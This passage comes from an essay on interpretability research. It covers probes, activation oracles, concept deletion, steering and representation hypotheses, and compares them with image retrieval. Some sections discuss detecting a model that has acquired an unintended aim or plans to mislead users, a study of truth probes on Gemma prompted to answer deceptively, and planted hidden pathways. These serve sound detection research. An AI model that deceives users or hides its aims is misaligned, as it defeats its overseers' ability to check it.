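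In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li and colleagues found that models could succeed on tests from earlier work without seeing any activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information from the describing model rather than from the model whose activations it described.

A better test uses information that the second model couldn't have learned in training or inferred from the text. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such question-answering models on a wider range of tasks, then tested them on models that had been further trained on new information, such as made-up biographical facts. The oracles could recover some of this information even when it didn't appear in the input text, which is good evidence that their answers can come from the activations. They matched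 or beat the best other method on three of four tasks.

However, tests with planted information can only check answers that researchers already know. If a model had acquired an aim that nobody gave it, researchers would have no known answer to check against, and the question-answering model might never have seen anything similar in training. The question-answering model would still produce a grammatical and plausible sentence, because it learned to do so from text, so an answer's fluency is no evidence that the answer is correct.

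*Modal Aphasia* (2025) shows that a model can be much worse at describing a concept than at using it. Researchers taught multimodal models made-up names for simple visual concepts. The models accurately drew new combinations of these concepts but described the concepts badly, sometimes no better than by guessing. The researchers could detect this because they had designed the concepts and could measure the drawings. With an unfamiliar activation, they would have had only the model's description.

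Someone who searches for a dog can check the results by looking at them, without knowing anything about CLIP, but nobody can look at 4,096 numbers and see whether "the model is planning to mislead the user" describes them correctly. A second explainer helps only if it makes different mistakes, and two explainers trained on the same planted examples may well make the same ones. A more independent check is to change the activation and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. If removing the supposed plan leaves the misleading answer unchanged, either the description is wrong or the researchers didn't remove the plan properly, or both. If the answer changes, that supports the description, though another description might have predicted the same change.

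## Where does the comparison between retrieval and interpretability break down?

Retrieval researchers knew what their features measured but not whether the results suited the user, so they relied on the user's judgement to decide whether a search had worked. An explanation of a neural network, by contrast, has to agree with what the network computes, even if a different explanation would make more sense to the reader.

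### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, both of which are 1 for photographs of dogs and 0 for everything else, and the rest of the network uses only the first to produce its answer. A probe trained on the second number would match people's labels perfectly, but it would be a bad explanation of the network's answer because changing that number would not change the answer.

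Researchers call information decodable if a probe can extract it from an activation. The network may not use that information, so they test for use separately by changing the activation and observing the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that much of the literature conflates decodability with use.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions within a single small vision transformer they trained to count black squares and rectangles. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a vector for each patch, plus a summary vector from which it produces its answer. They used activation patching, which copies part of the activation from one input into the network's processing of another. For example, they ran the network on a picture of two objects and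 on the same picture with one object removed, then copied the vector for the remaining object from the first run into the second and let the network finish.

In the middle layers, swapping in the copied vector changed the network's answer from one to two, even though the vector came from a patch that looked identical in both pictures. Linear probes extracted the total count poorly from these vectors. In the final layers, probes extracted it with more than 90 percent accuracy, but swapping the vectors no longer affected the answer. The same pattern appeared in 20 pairs of pictures. This was one network and a very artificial task, but it shows that a probe can be most accurate in layers where swapping the vectors has the least effect on the answer.

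The retrieval standard, agreement with human labels, is still the right one for some purposes. A company that uses a probe to flag harmful requests needs the flags to be correct, whether or not the model uses the same information. Video researchers' findings about detectors that fail on a new channel apply directly to such a probe. If the aim is to explain the model, agreement with human labels is only the first test. The retrieval literature covers failures on that test at length, but includes very little about what to do after a method passes it.

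### Too many directions to choose from

A classifier given only histograms could not separate two pictures with the same histogram, because the histogram had discarded the difference. Activations often have the opposite problem, which is that they retain too much. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) trained probes on Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. Probes that could use all 4,096 numbers in an activation did about as well as possible at every layer, so their scores did not show where the model used the information.

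A probe restricted to a single direction was more helpful. It was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where changing the activation along that direction also had the largest effect on the model. But the probe worked well across the first 16 layers, so its accuracy alone couldn't have identified layer 5. In part of another model, BAGEL, probes succeeded only at certain layers, and changing the activation along a single direction had no effect.

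A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can all be exactly perpendicular. If we allow any two to have a cosine similarity of up to 0.2, so that they interfere only slightly, a standard probability argument shows that more than 10^17 will fit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a related result, that the number of concepts a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of units, even if a linear method must be able to read each one.

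A researcher also has to choose the right concept to look for. Lee, Canby and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99 percent of the time. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

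*Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) recommends checks on concept activation vectors, such as computing them at several layers and comparing the vectors for related concepts. These checks can expose a bad choice but can't prove that a choice is right.

The most pessimistic lesson from image retrieval, that the information may be gone, is much less relevant to neural networks. Ambiguity is still a problem, but in a different form. Better features eventually helped retrieval researchers enormously, but a richer activation won't help an interpretability researcher choose a direction, because it contains even more directions to choose from.

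### Deleting a concept

A researcher who has found a direction v for a concept, scaled to length 1, can delete it from an activation a:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

The product a · v measures how far the activation extends along v, and the formula subtracts that multiple of v. Suppose the direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (4, 3). The product is 4.8, so we subtract 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), which leaves (1.12, −0.84). The new activation is perpendicular to v, so a probe that uses this direction gives the same score whether or not the picture has stripes.

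But the first number has fallen from 4 to 1.12. If the network also uses that number to represent brightness, we have made it represent a much darker picture, and a change in its answer might have nothing to do with stripes.

Deleting one direction may also be too little, because other directions can carry the same information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new probe could do little better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

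BERT could see the words it had to predict in this test, and its accuracy before any deletion was 94 percent.

| Deleted property | Accuracy of probe before deletion | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
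| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech clearly mattered to BERT's predictions. When the researchers hid words and deleted part-of-speech information, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with words like "rotate", "say" and "final". Information about phrase boundaries was easy to decode, but deleting it did not harm the predictions.

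The effect was largest for grammatical relations, but it is hard to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

Elazar and colleagues found practically no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage from deleting that property. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence about properties in general. The result for phrase boundaries is more persuasive, but it applies only to the last layer. When the researchers hid the words and deleted the boundaries from earlier layers, they found some effect in the middle of the network, so BERT may have finished using this information before the last layer.

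### When decoding and use agree

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied a case where a probe did find something that BERT uses. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb must be singular because "boy" is. Probes on BERT's last layer correctly identified whether the subject was singular or plural 99.4 percent of the time. When the researchers edited the activation to turn singular into plural, or the reverse, BERT switched to the wrong form of the verb almost every time with the best method.

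Completeness measures whether a method fully changed the intended property, and selectivity measures whether it left another property alone. The best edit scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. The method that Elazar and colleagues had used to delete information scored 0.33 and 0.78. Some deletions may therefore have been harmless because they were incomplete.

Canby and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low score. No English sentence has a subject whose number has been erased, so the probes that measured completeness weren't trained on activations like the one deletion produces, and their output may not mean much. Either way, when a concept has a natural opposite, as singular and plural do, replacing one value with the other is a better test than deletion.

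Steering is another kind of edit, which adds a multiple of a direction:

a′ = a + αv

A larger α steers the model more strongly. In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of a latent they had found for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model write about the bridge. This shows that the latent can cause such text, but not that the model normally depends on it when the bridge comes up. Deleting the latent would test that dependence more directly.

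Results can also vary between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for relations between specific concepts and the broader ones that include them. In two Llama models, directions that predicted the relation well also influenced the models' output fairly strongly. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often about as easy to decode, but its directions had little influence. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that deleting the directions used by successful probes affected a reasoning model only weakly, or no more than deleting random directions did.

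Even a direction that affects behaviour may contain parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined the truth probe developed by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively, then ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" was to them. The top 200 on each list had only 22 latents in common, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

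Deleting latents that were high on both lists changed up to 27 percent of the answers. Deleting latents that were high only on the probe's list changed about 6 percent, and deleting random ones changed 1 percent. When the researchers chose the latents using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 percent for latents high on both lists and 8.5 percent for those high only on the probe's list. The latents high only on the probe's list therefore had less influence on the answers, but they still had some.

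The deletions didn't make the model honest either. In one test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. The deleted latents had pushed the model towards saying "true". Finding them is useful, but it isn't the same as finding where the model represents the truth.

Interpretability researchers can edit a network's internal representations and see whether its answer changes. Image retrieval researchers could use labels to check whether a detector was right, but they couldn't make comparable edits inside a user's head, so their experience is less relevant here. Still, most of these editing experiments begin with a direction learned from labelled examples. If the direction for "boat" partly represents water, deleting it removes some of the water too. If the network's answer then changes, the researcher still won't know whether the boat or the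 water mattered.

### Activations that would never occur naturally

An edit can also produce an activation unlike any that the network normally produces, even when it only combines parts of normal activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a network's normal activations for some class each consist of two numbers and all lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Two of these activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are on the edge of the circle. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

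Grant and colleagues found such shifts with three common kinds of intervention, including steering with a difference of means and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The shifts are harmless if they don't affect the rest of the network, but they may activate a pathway that is never active on ordinary inputs. The experiment can then produce the expected answer for a reason unrelated to how the network usually works.

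Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Liu and Chen (2026) studied it in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. Measuring how far an edited activation was from the nearest normal ones didn't reveal which successful interventions depended on a planted pathway. In a test involving "he" and "she", the edits that depended on one were, if anything, closer to normal than the others.

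Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later units to stay within their usual ranges and checking whether the intervention still worked. This usually identified the false successes when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside those ranges. It was much less reliable when each unit's value was normal and only the combination of values was unusual.

The researchers then applied the check to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did, but in that test the researchers had barred the intervention from using the direction that normally carries the information. Ordinary interventions may therefore be fairly safe, though the check could have missed the unusual combinations.

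*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is a good example of how to reduce the risk. It compares the size of its edits with the natural variation in Gemma 3's activations, and makes equally large edits at a neighbouring position, where they have much less effect. It also gets consistent results from five kinds of intervention, and an artefact that could explain one of these results is unlikely to explain all five.

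### Are human concepts already directions?

There was no reason to expect a colour histogram to reflect human concepts, but a language model learns from text that people wrote, so human concepts might be a useful way for it to organise information. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If it is true, it makes sense to search for concepts with linear probes, concept vectors and sparse autoencoders, because these methods all find directions.

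Early evidence came from word vectors. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is similar to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. GloVe word vectors solved 75 percent of such analogies in an early test, but fewer than 30 percent in a larger and more varied one.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that every concept a network uses is a direction, and the weak version is that some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding form of the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models, but accepts that directions approximate many concepts well. The weak version is hard to disprove because finding a concept that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee, Canby and colleagues recommend making claims about a particular concept, model,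 layer and dataset, and stating whether the claim is that the concept can be decoded or that the model uses it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

Days of the week are a clear exception to the strong version. Some language models arrange them in a circle, which makes sense because Sunday leads back to Monday. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and we steer from Monday to Thursday in a straight line. Halfway there, the activation is 0.22 from the centre, far from every day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along the curved surface they normally occupy, which here would mean passing through Tuesday and Wednesday. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations as sums of many nearly perpendicular shapes,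 only some of which are straight.

Even ordinary relations between words don't always have a linear form. Lee, Canby and colleagues report that a linear formula could predict a country's capital from the country's activation, but not a company's chief executive from the company's. Such formulas tended to work only for pairs that often occurred together in the training text. The video detectors also worked better for frequent concepts, although the cause may be different.

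The survey also points out that the mathematical arguments for linear representations apply to a model's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear representations in the middle layers. Many papers assume the linear representation hypothesis to justify a linear method, which is risky if the method uses a layer that the proof doesn't cover.

### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

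If networks trained on different data arrived at the same representation, that would suggest the representation reflects the world rather than the particulars of one training run. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging in this way as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

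Their main evidence used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they used an image network to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten most similar captions. A picture's score is the share of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions, so two matches give a score of 0.2. They averaged this score over the collection. Stronger language models agreed more closely with image networks.

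*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with larger collections. For one pair of networks, the score was 0.135 with 1,024 items and 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both networks may match a car with another car because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the image network may find cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds captions about the same make. Pavlidis's search for pictures of the family dog went wrong in much the same way as the collection grew.

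Koepke and colleagues concluded that the networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. The networks still agreed when each list covered the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of a fixed ten items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the collapse in agreement on ten-item lists to the larger collection, since the nearest ten of 15 million items are much closer together than the nearest ten of 1,024. This explanation doesn't restore the evidence that the networks agree on details.

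*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, which raises the scores of deeper networks because they have more layers to try. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between them did not match.

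*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise finds more agreement about relationships between items than about distances. But Shi and colleagues showed that correcting for the choice of the best layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still tended to increase with the size of the language model, so they consider global convergence an open question.

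Agreement between networks wouldn't be enough to show that they use human concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that we can't tell what internal structures represent just from their similarity. For example, two networks trained on photographs of boats at sea could both confuse boats with water. The 2024 survey by Lee and colleagues includes a hierarchy extracted from an image network that had learned to name animals. The hierarchy grouped the animals by the look of their typical backgrounds, whereas WordNet groups them by zoology.

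There is now good reason to expect that networks trained on human language and pictures represent common, broad concepts such as "dog" or "France" in a way that a probe can find. The failures of colour histograms are therefore a poor guide to interpretability for these concepts. Retrieval researchers' trouble with rare concepts and fine distinctions is more relevant, because the evidence for shared or simple representations is also weakest there.
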